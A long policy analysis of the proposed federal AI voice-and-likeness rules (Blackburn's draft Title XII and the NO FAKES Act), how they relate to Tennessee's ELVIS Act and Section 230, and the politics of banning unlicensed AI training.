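In the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) post *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, Mullin (2026) objects to the same gap in the separate Senate bill, S. 4591, and warns that any platform that guesses wrong faces penalties of up to $750,000 per work. The EFF and its allies say this would give anyone who dislikes lawful speech a "heckler's veto" over it. The $750,000 maximum applies to a service that made no good-faith effort to comply. A site with a working takedown system that misjudged one parody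 would more likely owe $25,000, which is still a strong reason to remove the parody.

The penalty for false notices might not protect the comedian either. Even if the parody exception made the song lawful, the record company would be telling the truth when it called the song an unauthorized digital replica. The company would have to review in good faith whether the song was a replica, but not whether an exception applied. A judge might still penalize the company for misrepresenting that the replica was "not authorized by the right holder or by other law", but the comedian would have to argue that Title XII's own exceptions count as "other law".

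Supporters reply that the exceptions protect legitimate speech. In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, Universal Music praises S. 4591 for securing "First Amendment protections", and Disney praises its safeguards for "legitimate storytelling". Title XII has nearly the same exceptions. Disney's support suggests that a large studio can work with them, but such a studio has lawyers who can assess each use in advance.

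YouTube would receive many of the takedown notices, so its support suggests that a large site could manage the duties. But YouTube already matches uploads automatically for copyright owners, and it would lose little by removing one user's parody.

The EFF (2025) also objects that platforms would have to search for copies and would use filters that catch partial matches. But the text covers only later uploads that match the fingerprint of a reported replica, and it imposes no other duty to monitor. The group's stronger objection is that filters can't judge context. If a journalist uploaded an entire cloned song to show readers that it was fake, the filter would find the same match as if someone had uploaded it as real. The platform would have to remove the journalist's copy to be sure of keeping its safe harbor.

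The EFF also warns about notices against apps and code. The sender would have to claim that the tool was one of the prohibited kinds, not just that somebody had misused it. But an app store would have less protection when judging tools than when judging songs. The rule that limits a service's liability to actual losses covers only mistakes about whether material is a digital replica, and the sender's duty of good-faith review covers only that question too. Congress could extend both rules to tools.

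Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) criticizes the 14-day deadline for suing, which Title XII took from the 2025 bill. Two weeks is very little time for a writer to find a lawyer, investigate and file a federal lawsuit, and many would give up. The service must take reasonable steps to inform the uploader of a removal, so the organization is wrong to complain that authors wouldn't receive notice.

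Authors Alliance also worries about subpoenas that identify anonymous users. An employee who anonymously satirized a company's chief executive in a cloned voice could be identified before any judge considered whether the satire was lawful. The draft doesn't require the site to warn the employee first. The executive would have to swear to use the name only to protect rights under Title XII, but would still know who the employee was.

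A plaintiff can already sue an unknown person and ask a judge for a subpoena to identify them, and many courts examine the strength of the claim before they allow one. Congress could require a similar review in digital replica cases. Supporters can argue that singers need a way to identify the people they want to sue. This review would preserve one, but it would make enforcement slower and more expensive for singers.

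The broadest objection is constitutional. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and eight other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in a July 2025 letter that the earlier Senate bill would "struggle to survive constitutional review". They asked senators to examine existing laws first and fill any gaps with narrower ones. Courts normally uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Title XII would be easiest to defend when applied to fraud and fake sexual images, and harder to defend when applied to the fan's song, because he told listeners that it was AI-generated.

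Supporters could cite a 1977 Supreme Court decision about Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball. The Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect a television station from liability for broadcasting his entire act without permission. The justices were concerned about his ability to earn a living from the act, and a singer could make the same argument about her voice. But the station showed Zacchini's actual performance, while the fan's song contains a performance the singer never gave. The case therefore supports a right of this general kind but doesn't settle whether Title XII goes too far.

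### How the title relates to Section 230

Section 230, added to the Communications Act in 1996, generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of what its users post. It doesn't limit intellectual property law, so a record label can sue a website for copyright infringement.

Courts disagree about whether that exception includes state publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits it to federal intellectual property law. The Third Circuit disagreed in 2021 and let the news anchor Karen Hepp pursue a Pennsylvania publicity claim against Facebook over an advertisement that used her photograph.

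Title XII avoids this dispute by stating that it is a law "pertaining to intellectual property" for purposes of Section 230. A singer could therefore sue a video site that ignored her notice, and the site would have to rely on Title XII's safe harbor.

Title III of the draft would repeal Section 230, which would make the declaration in Title XII largely unnecessary but leave the safe harbor in place. The repeal would matter more for other claims over a digital replica, such as defamation. Blackburn's office cites a Baltimore high school athletic director who was arrested after using AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks. Under Title XII, the principal could demand that a site remove the recording. Without Section 230, he might also be able to sue the site for defamation, and Title XII's safe harbor wouldn't protect the site from that claim.

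The repeal would therefore give websites another reason to remove realistic fakes quickly, including satire that someone might call defamatory. It would also end Section 230's protection for websites that remove material in good faith. Title XII doesn't expressly replace this protection, so uploaders might find it easier to challenge removals, although most websites' terms of service allow them. S. 4591 doesn't repeal Section 230, so its declaration about intellectual property would have its full effect.

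### The counter-notice in S. 4591

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains S. 4591 as introduced on 20 May and as amended by the Judiciary Committee in June. Both versions keep Title XII's prohibited acts and fixed sums but change how uploaders can respond to a takedown.

Instead of suing, the fan could send the site a counter-notice. He would have to explain, under penalty of perjury, why the song was not a replica, was authorized, or was covered by an exception or another defense. The site could then forward the counter-notice to the record company, wait at least 14 days, and restore the song. If the company sued during that time, the song would stay down. The company would have to decide whether the dispute was worth a lawsuit, a decision Title XII leaves to the fan.

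Manatt calls this the most significant change and traces it to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that created copyright's takedown system. S. 4591 offers uploaders less than that law does. Donaldson (2026) writes in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the site restores the material if nobody sues within 14 days, but under the bill's text, the site follows these steps only if it "opts to replace" the material. It could ignore every counter-notice and keep its safe harbor, whereas a service that ignores a valid counter-notice under the copyright system loses its protection against the uploader's claims over the removal.

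The fan would also have to sign on paper before a notary, whereas copyright law accepts an electronic signature, as the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* notes. The coalition is a trade association for the adult entertainment industry. The fan would have to give his address and telephone number and agree that the company could sue him in federal court. He would owe at least $25,000, five times the fixed sum for posting the song, if he knowingly made a false statement or failed to consider in good faith whether his claims were true. An anonymous satirist might reasonably decide to leave the work offline.

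S. 4591 also improves the takedown notice by requiring the sender to state a good-faith belief that none of the exceptions applies. A sender who made that statement without considering the exceptions would be treated as having knowingly made a false statement. The record company could therefore no longer avoid a penalty by showing that the comedian's song was a replica. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) argues that the new remedies still "lack the teeth" to deter a malicious sender. A penalty of at least $25,000 is large enough to make most senders careful, but the comedian would have to sue to collect it.

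The counter-notice partly addresses the objection about platforms' judgment. A site could restore a disputed parody after the waiting period without deciding whether a court would consider it a parody. But the site would still take a risk by leaving the parody up from the start, because S. 4591 keeps Title XII's narrow rule on reasonable mistakes.

### Libraries, schools and streaming services

The Library Copyright Alliance's *NO FAKES Letter* (2025) asked senators to exclude libraries from liability and to add "education" to the list of protected uses. S. 4591 grants the first request by exempting nonprofit libraries and archives that have trained staff, a public service mission, and lawfully acquired collections open to the public or outside researchers. It doesn't add "education," but it exempts accredited nonprofit educational institutions for activities with no commercial purpose. Employees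 of exempt institutions get the same protection when they are doing their jobs.

The sponsors' announcement describes this as an exemption for "libraries, archives, and research institutions", but the text has no separate category for research institutions. A university laboratory could publish replicas without permission to test detection software, but an independent nonprofit laboratory would have to rely on the exception for scholarship.

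The streaming changes deal with how music reaches services such as Spotify. Record companies and commercial distributors supply most of the songs, while users may upload podcasts and other material. Hosting any user uploads would make a music service an "online service" under Title XII, but the safe harbor would cover only those uploads. A cloned song delivered by a distributor wouldn't count as one, so the safe harbor wouldn't clearly protect the service even if it removed the song promptly.

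S. 4591 counts a music service as an online service only if users upload a significant amount of its music, or if it mainly offers users' uploads. Other music services would be liable only if they knew about a replica or deliberately avoided knowing, and they could avoid liability by removing it as soon as feasible after learning of it. The bill would also expressly cover distributors who supply replicas, and they too could avoid liability by acting promptly. The Digital Media Association, which represents streaming services, called the new version a step forward but said issues remained.

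Under the bill, voluntarily using filtering tools also doesn't by itself prove that a company knew about a particular violation, so companies have one less reason to avoid looking for replicas. A site that missed the deadline for registering an agent could try to show that it still made a good-faith effort to comply, which Title XII wouldn't allow. Stock image libraries such as Getty Images could opt in to the notice system.

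### What the committee changed in June

The committee's amendments address several earlier objections. The Senate text would require a living adult to sign a replica license personally, which resolves Jennifer Rothman's objection to signatures by managers. The change gives less protection to ordinary people who click through a platform's terms of service, an example in the EFF coalition's letter, because federal law generally accepts electronic signatures. They would have to rely on the requirement that a license describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity.

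Another amendment would stop creditors or a bankruptcy court from taking the right while the person is alive. Rothman's concern about vague descriptions in licenses still applies because the committee kept the existing wording.

The amendments would also give Elvis Presley's successors a clear way to obtain the federal right. Successors of someone who died at least ten years before enactment could register within 90 days after the law took effect if they showed authorized public use of the voice or likeness in the two years before enactment. Presley's right could last until August 2047 if his successors kept renewing it.

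Keeping an old recording or film on sale would count as public use, so a family like Robin Williams's could renew the right by keeping his films available, without licensing new replicas of him.

A new limit on liability covers accidental resemblance. If a company generated a voice for an advertisement and it sounded like a real singer, the company wouldn't be liable if the resemblance was purely coincidental and the singer either lacked public recognition or had a voice with no commercial value. A disclaimer wouldn't count as evidence of coincidence. The rule protects honest developers, though the knowledge requirement would usually protect them already, at least until the singer complained.

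Characters that players create or customize in a video game would no longer count as user-uploaded material, so hosting them wouldn't by itself make a game company an online service with takedown duties. Any digital replicas among these characters would still need permission or an exception.

Title XII exempts replicas "produced or used" for purposes such as satire, so someone who reposted a comedian's fake recording as genuine could argue that the comedian had produced it as satire. The amended bill exempts only replicas "used" for those purposes, which would make it easier to stop people from spreading a joke as fact while still protecting the comedian.

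| Issue | Title XII | S. 4591, May | S. 4591, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an uploader contests a removal | Sues within 14 days | Sends a notarized counter-notice | Same as May |
| Must the sender of a notice consider the exceptions? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Libraries, archives and nonprofit schools | No exemption | Exempt, with conditions | Same as May |
| Who may sign a living adult's license | The person or a representative | Same as Title XII | Only the person |
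| Coincidental resemblance | No special rule | No special rule | Limited protection |
| People who died more than ten years before enactment | No clear way to obtain the right | Same as Title XII | Successors can register |
| State laws on replicas that survive | Mainly those existing the day before enactment | Mainly those existing on 2 January 2025 | Same as May |

In July, the Cato Institute dismissed the latest changes as minor and called the bill a "dangerous assault on online expression". That undervalues the exemption for libraries and the counter-notice, which could spare many uploaders a lawsuit. The criticism is fairer of the rules on speech, because neither version of S. 4591 adds a flexible test like fair use or protects someone who clearly discloses that a replica is AI-generated, and both keep the subpoena for identifying anonymous users.

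## Tennessee's music industry and its voice law

Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, where singers, songwriters and record labels are an important constituency. The state passed its own law protecting voices, the ELVIS Act, two years before she released her draft. Title XII of the draft resembles that law in several ways and would operate alongside it.

### The music business in Nashville

In December 2020, the Nashville Area Chamber of Commerce (2020) published a study of the local music industry with Exploration, a company that administers music rights. According to the study, music and entertainment accounted for 80,757 jobs in the Nashville area and a total economic impact of $15.6 billion. Music alone accounted for 21,878 direct jobs in 2019, up 29 percent since 2012, and an impact of $8.6 billion. Only Los Angeles and New York had more music jobs.

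Such totals depend heavily on what the researchers count. The State of Tennessee's *State Announces Launch of West Tennessee Music Census* reports just over 60,000 music and entertainment jobs for the whole state, fewer than the chamber found in Nashville alone. The chamber's study also predates AI song generators, so it can't show how many jobs those generators put at risk.

People in the industry depend on different rights. Songwriters earn royalties from compositions, and labels earn most of their money from recordings. A star singer may own neither copyright, but her voice is valuable because fans recognize it. *The Next Music Asset*, from the law firm Paul Hastings, points out that a company can own recordings or compositions without controlling AI replicas of the performer's voice.

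Session vocalists are in a weaker position. They usually earn a fee for singing backing parts or demos, the rough recordings that songwriters use to pitch songs to stars. Few listeners would recognize their voices, so an imitation might not be "readily identifiable" enough for Title XII. If a songwriter makes a demo with an AI voice that resembles nobody, the session singer loses the fee and has no claim. Title XV wouldn't help much either, because any payment for training would go first to copyright owners.

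### AI in country music

The best-known authorized use of AI in country music involves Randy Travis, whose 2013 stroke left him largely unable to sing. In May 2024, Warner Music Nashville released "Where That Came From", a new song in his voice. The singer James Dupré recorded the vocal, and Travis's longtime producer, Kyle Lehning, used AI trained on Travis's old recordings to make it sound like Travis. Under Title XII, the song would probably be a digital replica, and a written license from Travis would make it legal.

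In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. This is weak evidence that country fans like AI music, because the chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, and a song can lead it with a few thousand sales. The song also points to a limit of Title XII, which gives nobody a claim over an AI singer whose voice doesn't resemble any real person's.

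Some musicians want protection against broader kinds of imitation. Jason Isbell and several others have filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts accusing Suno of exploiting the attributes that identify them, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

Country singers have also taken the issue to Congress. Lainey Wilson told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that artists needed protection from unauthorized use of their voices and likenesses. Martina McBride supported the NO FAKES Act at a Senate hearing on 21 May 2025. Both are established stars with recognizable voices, and such a law helps performers like them most.

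### Blackburn's earlier work on music

Before entering Congress, Blackburn ran Tennessee's film, entertainment and music commission in the mid-1990s. As a member of the House, she supported the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which lets streaming services get one blanket license for compositions instead of finding every songwriter and publisher. The organization that collects and distributes royalties under that license is in Nashville. The act also extended federal protection to recordings made before 1972.

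She has also tried for years to make ordinary radio stations pay for recordings. In 2015 she and Democratic Representative Jerrold Nadler introduced the Fair Play Fair Pay Act, which would have required stations to pay performers and labels. It didn't pass. In the Senate, she has sponsored a similar bill, the American Music Fairness Act, with Democrat Alex Padilla.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's AI bills continue this effort to get technology and media companies to pay for music. The Nashville Songwriters Association International backs both her draft and the separate NO FAKES bill. In statements collected by Blackburn's office, the association's director, Bart Herbison, says NO FAKES "emulates the ELVIS ACT", and David Israelite of the National Music Publishers' Association calls it essential but says creators still need protection against unlicensed training. Songwriters and publishers have good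 reason to want both protections, since a right in a singer's voice doesn't pay the person who wrote the song.

### What the ELVIS Act changed

Tennessee's law on identity grew out of a dispute over Elvis Presley's image. After he died in 1977, a Memphis foundation planned to raise money for a statue of him by giving donors small pewter copies. A company that held rights to market his image objected, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1980 that Presley's right of publicity had ended with his death. In 1984, state legislators made a person's name, photograph and likeness a form of property that heirs could inherit. The law dealt mainly with advertising, merchandise and fundraising.

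Governor Bill Lee signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act on 21 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 July. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) added voice to the 1984 law and defined it as a sound that people can readily identify with a particular individual, whether it is the person's actual voice or a "simulation". The act does not mention artificial intelligence, and an imitation by a human singer can count.

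The act also made people liable for publishing, performing or distributing someone's voice or likeness when they know the person hasn't authorized it, even if they aren't selling anything. Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, a guide to state laws, calls this a significant expansion. The change matters more for voices than for pictures, because the statute still defines "likeness" as the use of an image for commercial purposes.

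Another new rule applies to software or a service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, if the provider knows that the person hasn't given permission. As under Title XII, a general voice-cloning program would probably be legal.

Record companies can sue too, if they have an exclusive recording contract with the singer or an exclusive license to distribute recordings of her performances. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the NO FAKES Act draws on the Tennessee law and contains a similar provision. The federal bill may also have influenced the ELVIS Act, since Blackburn and her cosponsors released their first draft five months before Lee signed the Tennessee law.

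A successful plaintiff can recover actual losses and the violator's profits, but the act sets no minimum award. Only members of the armed forces can get triple damages and legal fees. A little-known singer might therefore win and still lose money on the case. Courts can also order violators to stop and to destroy unauthorized material and the equipment used to reproduce it.

Knowing violations can also be crimes. The 1984 law made unauthorized use a Class A misdemeanor, which in Tennessee carries up to 11 months and 29 days in jail. *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), from Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, shows that legislators did not change that clause in 2024 but widened the list of unauthorized uses it refers to. Someone who knowingly posts a cloned song could apparently be prosecuted.

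The exceptions cover news, commentary, satire, parody and some portrayals of real people, but only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. The exceptions give a filmmaker little extra certainty, because the Constitution would protect the film anyway. *Striking the Right Balance*, a law review article on state replica laws, argues that the act's "sweeping" liability could discourage expressive works. A tribute singer's album, for example, seems to fall within the act if listeners can readily identify the imitated star, and the singer would have to rely on a constitutional defense.

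### The ELVIS Act and Title XII compared

| | ELVIS Act | Title XII |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Voice and visual likeness |
| Human imitators | Can be liable | Not covered |
| Selling the right during life | Allowed | Prohibited; most adult licenses last at most 10 years |
| After death | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use | 10 years, then renewable for five years at a time, up to 70 years in total |
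| Tools | Primary purpose or function is to imitate a particular person | Made, mainly useful or marketed for unauthorized replicas of specific people |
| Can a label sue? | Yes, with an exclusive contract or license | Yes, with an exclusive contract or license |
| Money | Actual losses and profits | The same, or fixed sums from $5,000; punitive damages for willful violations |
| Legal fees for a winning plaintiff | Only for members of the armed forces | Yes |
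| Criminal penalty | Class A misdemeanor | None |
| Exceptions | Listed uses, as far as the First Amendment protects them | Listed uses, with their own conditions |
| Takedown system | None | Yes |

Title XII would be more useful than the ELVIS Act to a singer with small losses, because she could collect a fixed sum and her legal fees. The ELVIS Act is more useful against human imitators and can protect performers for longer after they die. Since 2024, keeping an identifiable recording or film on sale has counted as commercial use, so heirs can preserve the right without approving any new product.

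### The first lawsuits

One of the first prominent suits under the ELVIS Act concerns a human singer, not AI. In November 2025, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola in Nashville over a college football advertisement. The estate claims that an advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer to sound as much like him as possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). Coca-Cola denied unlawfully exploiting Cash's voice and asked the judge to dismiss the claims, according to American Songwriter's *Coca-Cola Denies Claims in Johnny Cash Estate Lawsuit*.

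The dispute closely resembles Bette Midler's case against Ford. The 2024 amendment gave the estate a much clearer claim by adding voice, which the 1984 statute didn't list. Title XII would give the estate no claim, because the imitation wasn't computer-generated.

Presley's rights holders sued the AI music generator Suno in California on 6 November 2026 for copyright infringement and violations of the ELVIS Act, and submitted nearly 50 recorded examples, according to Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. They want damages and the destruction of unauthorized copies, including those in datasets. Suno says it blocks requests naming specific artists and songs, and screens uploaded audio and lyrics.

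The act's rule on tools doesn't fit Suno well, because the service generates all kinds of songs. The rights holders would have a stronger argument that Suno itself makes Presley's voice available to the public, but they would then have to show that Suno knew the use was unauthorized. Suno could cite its filters as evidence that it tries to prevent imitation, though the rights holders could use them to argue that it knew about the problem.

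The case also shows why Tennessee's ELVIS Act would still matter if Congress passed the draft. On the literal reading of Title XII, Presley's federal right would already have expired. Title XII also protects the makers of general-purpose tools from liability for replicas that users publish, and the ELVIS Act has no such safe harbor.

### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans tried to use President Trump's tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI for 10 years. They later revised the ban so that states that kept regulating AI would lose access to federal subsidies. Supporters argued that differing state laws were slowing American companies in their competition with China.

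Blackburn feared the ban would block the ELVIS Act, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, replied that the text didn't affect the Tennessee law "in any way", according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025).

The two senators nevertheless negotiated a compromise at the end of June that shortened the ban to five years and let states keep some laws, including those on children's online safety and on name, likeness and voice. Blackburn dropped her plan to remove the provision and said she was "pleased" with the exemptions, according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025).

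But the exemptions covered only laws that didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test because AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal and said it simply named some types of general law that the ban would exempt.

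The ELVIS Act targets AI less narrowly than Arnold and Bullock claimed, as the Cash suit later showed. But they were right about the risk, because any company facing an ELVIS Act claim could have argued that the burden was disproportionate, and a singer would have had to win that dispute first.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. She then joined Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the whole provision. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* recounts her floor speech, in which she complained that Congress hadn't passed the NO FAKES or COPIED Acts, while states had acted.

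The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July 2025, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, since even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. He said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025).

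The ELVIS Act gave Blackburn a specific reason to oppose the ban, and her decision was pivotal if Cruz counted the votes correctly. The ban also failed for other reasons. Most Republican governors opposed it, as did parents who blamed online services for their children's deaths, and Blackburn's statement mentioned children and conservatives as well as creators.

### Would the ELVIS Act survive Title XII?

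Title XII would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. But it would preserve claims "regarding a digital replica" that existed under state law the day before enactment. A singer could therefore keep using the current ELVIS Act against an AI-generated song. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reached the same conclusion about the separate NO FAKES bill, which preserves claims that existed on 2 January 2025.

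The draft preserves causes of action (grounds for suing) that concern digital replicas, and a suit under the ELVIS Act over an AI copy of a voice plainly does. A defendant might object that the act never mentions digital replicas, but that argument is weak because the draft's test applies to the cause of action, not the act's wording. Another clause preserves existing claims over products "capable of producing" replicas, which should cover the act's rule on tools.

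Websites would then have to follow two sets of rules. Title XII's safe harbor protects them only from liability under Title XII. A video site that removed a cloned song after receiving a notice could still face an ELVIS Act claim if it had known earlier that the singer hadn't authorized the song. NetChoice, a technology industry group, complains that the separate bill doesn't create the uniform national standard its sponsors promised, according to Roll Call. The complaint applies even more to Blackburn's draft, whose later cutoff date would preserve more state laws.

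Tennessee would have less freedom to strengthen its law after enactment. Under Title XII alone, the likely results are:

| Later change by Tennessee | Would it stand? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A new right to sue over AI-generated songs | Probably not | The claim wouldn't have existed before enactment |
| Higher damages for existing claims over AI-generated songs | Unclear | The claim would be old but the remedy new |
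| Stricter rules for AI voices in advertisements | Probably | Courts may not treat ordinary advertisements as expressive works |
| New rules on human imitators | Yes | A human imitation isn't a digital replica |
| Longer jail terms | Probably | Title XII overrides causes of action, which normally means civil claims |
| A statute on sexually explicit or election-related replicas | Yes | Title XII expressly preserves such statutes |

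Section 1701 could give Tennessee more room to enforce the ELVIS Act. It applies "[n]otwithstanding any other provision" of the draft and preserves "any generally applicable law", including one that may address AI. Unlike the 2025 compromise, it has no test for disproportionate burdens. There is a good argument that the ELVIS Act's rules on voice are generally applicable, since they cover human singers as well as computers. The argument is weaker for the rule on tools because it mainly affects software.

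If section 1701 protects every general law on voice and likeness, however, Title XII would override very little, and its cutoff date would hardly matter. Courts try to avoid readings that make a clause pointless, so they could hold that Title XII's specific rule controls digital replicas, although the word "notwithstanding" supports the opposite reading. Congress could settle the question by stating which provision prevails.

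The current ELVIS Act would probably survive on either reading. A later amendment would be more likely to survive if it covered all imitations of a voice and didn't single out AI. Tennessee could avoid the dispute by amending its law before Congress acts. Blackburn, who becomes governor in January, would then decide whether to sign the amendment.

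## Why the likeness right advanced and the training ban did not

Blackburn's draft combined a right in voice and likeness with a ban on unlicensed AI training. In May 2026, she and three colleagues introduced the likeness right separately as S. 4591, and a Senate committee approved it the next month. But the training ban has stayed in the discussion draft, and the Trump administration has argued against its premise in a proposal to Congress and in federal court.

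### The White House framework

The White House released its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn released her draft. The framework is a list of recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. In its copyright section, the administration took the view that training AI on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", but acknowledged that others disagree and said the courts should decide. It asked Congress not to take "any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the question, as Giella reports.

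Section 1501 of the draft would be such an action, because judges would no longer decide whether unauthorized training is fair use. The request also covers the opposite, a law declaring all AI training fair use, which many AI companies would welcome. For that reason, the Recording Academy's *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI* calls the approach "a concession to creators", who can still try to win in court.

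Months earlier, in July 2025, Trump had said no AI program could succeed if it had to pay for "every single article, book, or anything else", according to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025). He called paying "not doable" and compared training a model to a person reading a book.

Blackburn presented her bill as a way to write the president's agenda into law, which is a fair description of much of the draft. Alston & Bird found that the draft generally reflects the framework's priorities but differs on copyright, the liability of AI developers, and the repeal of Section 230. Her claim is wrong on training. She couldn't have seen the framework's final wording before 20 March, but she put Trump's name on a training ban nearly eight months after he had rejected the idea of paying for every work.

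The framework also suggests that Congress help copyright owners negotiate as a group. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices, so if several hundred music publishers jointly set a fee for AI training, a developer could sue them for price fixing. Congress could remove that risk, but the White House suggested that such a law shouldn't address when or whether a developer needs a license. A developer could therefore refuse to negotiate and rely on fair use, which would leave the publishers with much less bargaining power than section 1501 would give them.

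In *Trump's copyright deal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), a law professor argues that fair use and licensing can coexist. Google won fair use cases over its image search and its scanned books, and also set up a program that pays news publishers to feature their work. An AI music company might likewise pay for studio files with separate vocal and instrument tracks, which it can't copy from a streaming service. Record labels would benefit more from such deals than songwriters, who have little to sell beyond permission to use the song.

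### The Justice Department's brief

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a 20-page statement of the administration's view in the Manhattan court where Judge Sidney Stein is handling copyright suits against OpenAI by the New York Times, other newspapers and book authors. Federal law lets the department give the government's opinion in cases where the government isn't a party. The filing appears to be the first of its kind in the AI training cases, and it doesn't bind the judge, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

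The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that a ruling against OpenAI would slow American AI development and help competitors in countries that don't consistently respect US intellectual property. It also argues that, within the US, only the largest technology companies might be able to afford license fees, and that most of the money would go to established publishers with large archives. The department calls these fees "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies".

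The department was more cautious than Trump. It took no position on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible and argued only that paying for licenses would "at least hamper innovation". Its concern about startups is reasonable, because a fixed fee that OpenAI could afford might ruin a small firm. But fees could rise with a company's revenue, and the collective licensing that the White House suggested would spare startups from negotiating with each copyright owner.

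The department also attacked the theory of market dilution, under which large numbers of AI-generated works can count as harm to the market for human ones. It called Judge Chhabria's treatment of the fourth fair use factor in *Kadrey* "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). This position is unfavorable to record labels, which need to show that AI-generated songs harm them even when the songs copy no melody or lyrics. But the brief concerns language models and written works, so its points about journalism and scientific research would carry less weight in a case about a service that generates pop songs.

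Copyright owners would keep some claims even if Stein agreed with the department's entire brief. Copyright scholar Matthew Sag points out that the department separates training from what a model later produces, so OpenAI could still be liable if ChatGPT reproduced an article. The department also treats collecting the data as a separate stage that may raise its own legal questions. The brief therefore offers little help to a developer that took its files from a pirate site, as Anthropic did before its $1.5 billion settlement.

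In March, the White House asked Congress to let the courts decide whether training AI on copyrighted works is lawful. By September, the administration was urging a judge to rule against copyright owners, including those who had accepted the courts as a neutral place to settle the issue.

### Other bills on training

Members of Congress can introduce a training ban regardless of the president's position, but none has introduced the ban in section 1501 as a standalone bill. Giella lists three proposals that would make developers liable for training on at least some copyrighted works: the COPIED Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, and Blackburn's draft. The first two have been introduced as bills, and neither would amend the fair use section of the Copyright Act.

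Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, S. 2367, in July 2025. It would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted works, including to train AI, without express prior consent. The bill is closer to Blackburn's December 2025 outline, which also included a right to sue over both, than to the text she released in March.

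Under section 1501, a songwriter would sue for copyright infringement, and the developer could no longer defend its training as fair use. Under S. 2367, as under the COPIED Act, she would sue because the developer lacked her consent, and fair use wouldn't clearly excuse that. S. 2367 could also help people who own no copyright, such as a session singer whose personal data a company had used.

S. 2367 conflicts with the White House's position. The courts could still decide whether training is fair use, but their ruling would matter much less if developers needed consent anyway.

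Organized copyright owners also had less reason to insist on the ban than their support for the draft suggests, because they already had large lawsuits under way. A failed attempt to pass the ban might have hurt them, since AI companies could tell judges that Congress had considered their position and declined to adopt it. Courts give such arguments little weight, but this one would have been awkward to answer. Performers had no comparable set of federal cases, because copyright doesn't protect a voice.

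### A trade over state AI laws

Blackburn and the White House broadly agreed on voice and likeness. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief, the March framework encouraged Congress to consider federal protection against the unauthorized distribution or commercial use of digital replicas. The administration could therefore support the NO FAKES Act without changing its position, and use the bill to bargain for a limit on state AI laws, which it wanted more.

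By 10 June, the White House was negotiating such a trade with senators, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Axios reporting. The package would block state regulation of AI for three years. In return, Congress would pass the NO FAKES Act, age verification requirements, and the Kids Online Safety Act, a Blackburn bill on platforms' duties to young users. Blackburn, who had helped defeat a longer block in 2025, was leading work on the text.

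A spokesperson for her office described the trade more modestly, telling Roll Call that it would include "limited subject-area preemption" of some AI and child safety laws. The difference matters in Tennessee because a general block on state AI regulation could have weakened the ELVIS Act, while one limited to particular subjects might have left it intact.

The spokesperson said the package would protect "kids, creators, and communities" but named only one creator bill, the NO FAKES Act, and left out the training ban, the subpoenas and the origin labels. Blackburn could ask the White House for a likeness right it already favored, but the White House would have had to give up its own position to accept a training ban.

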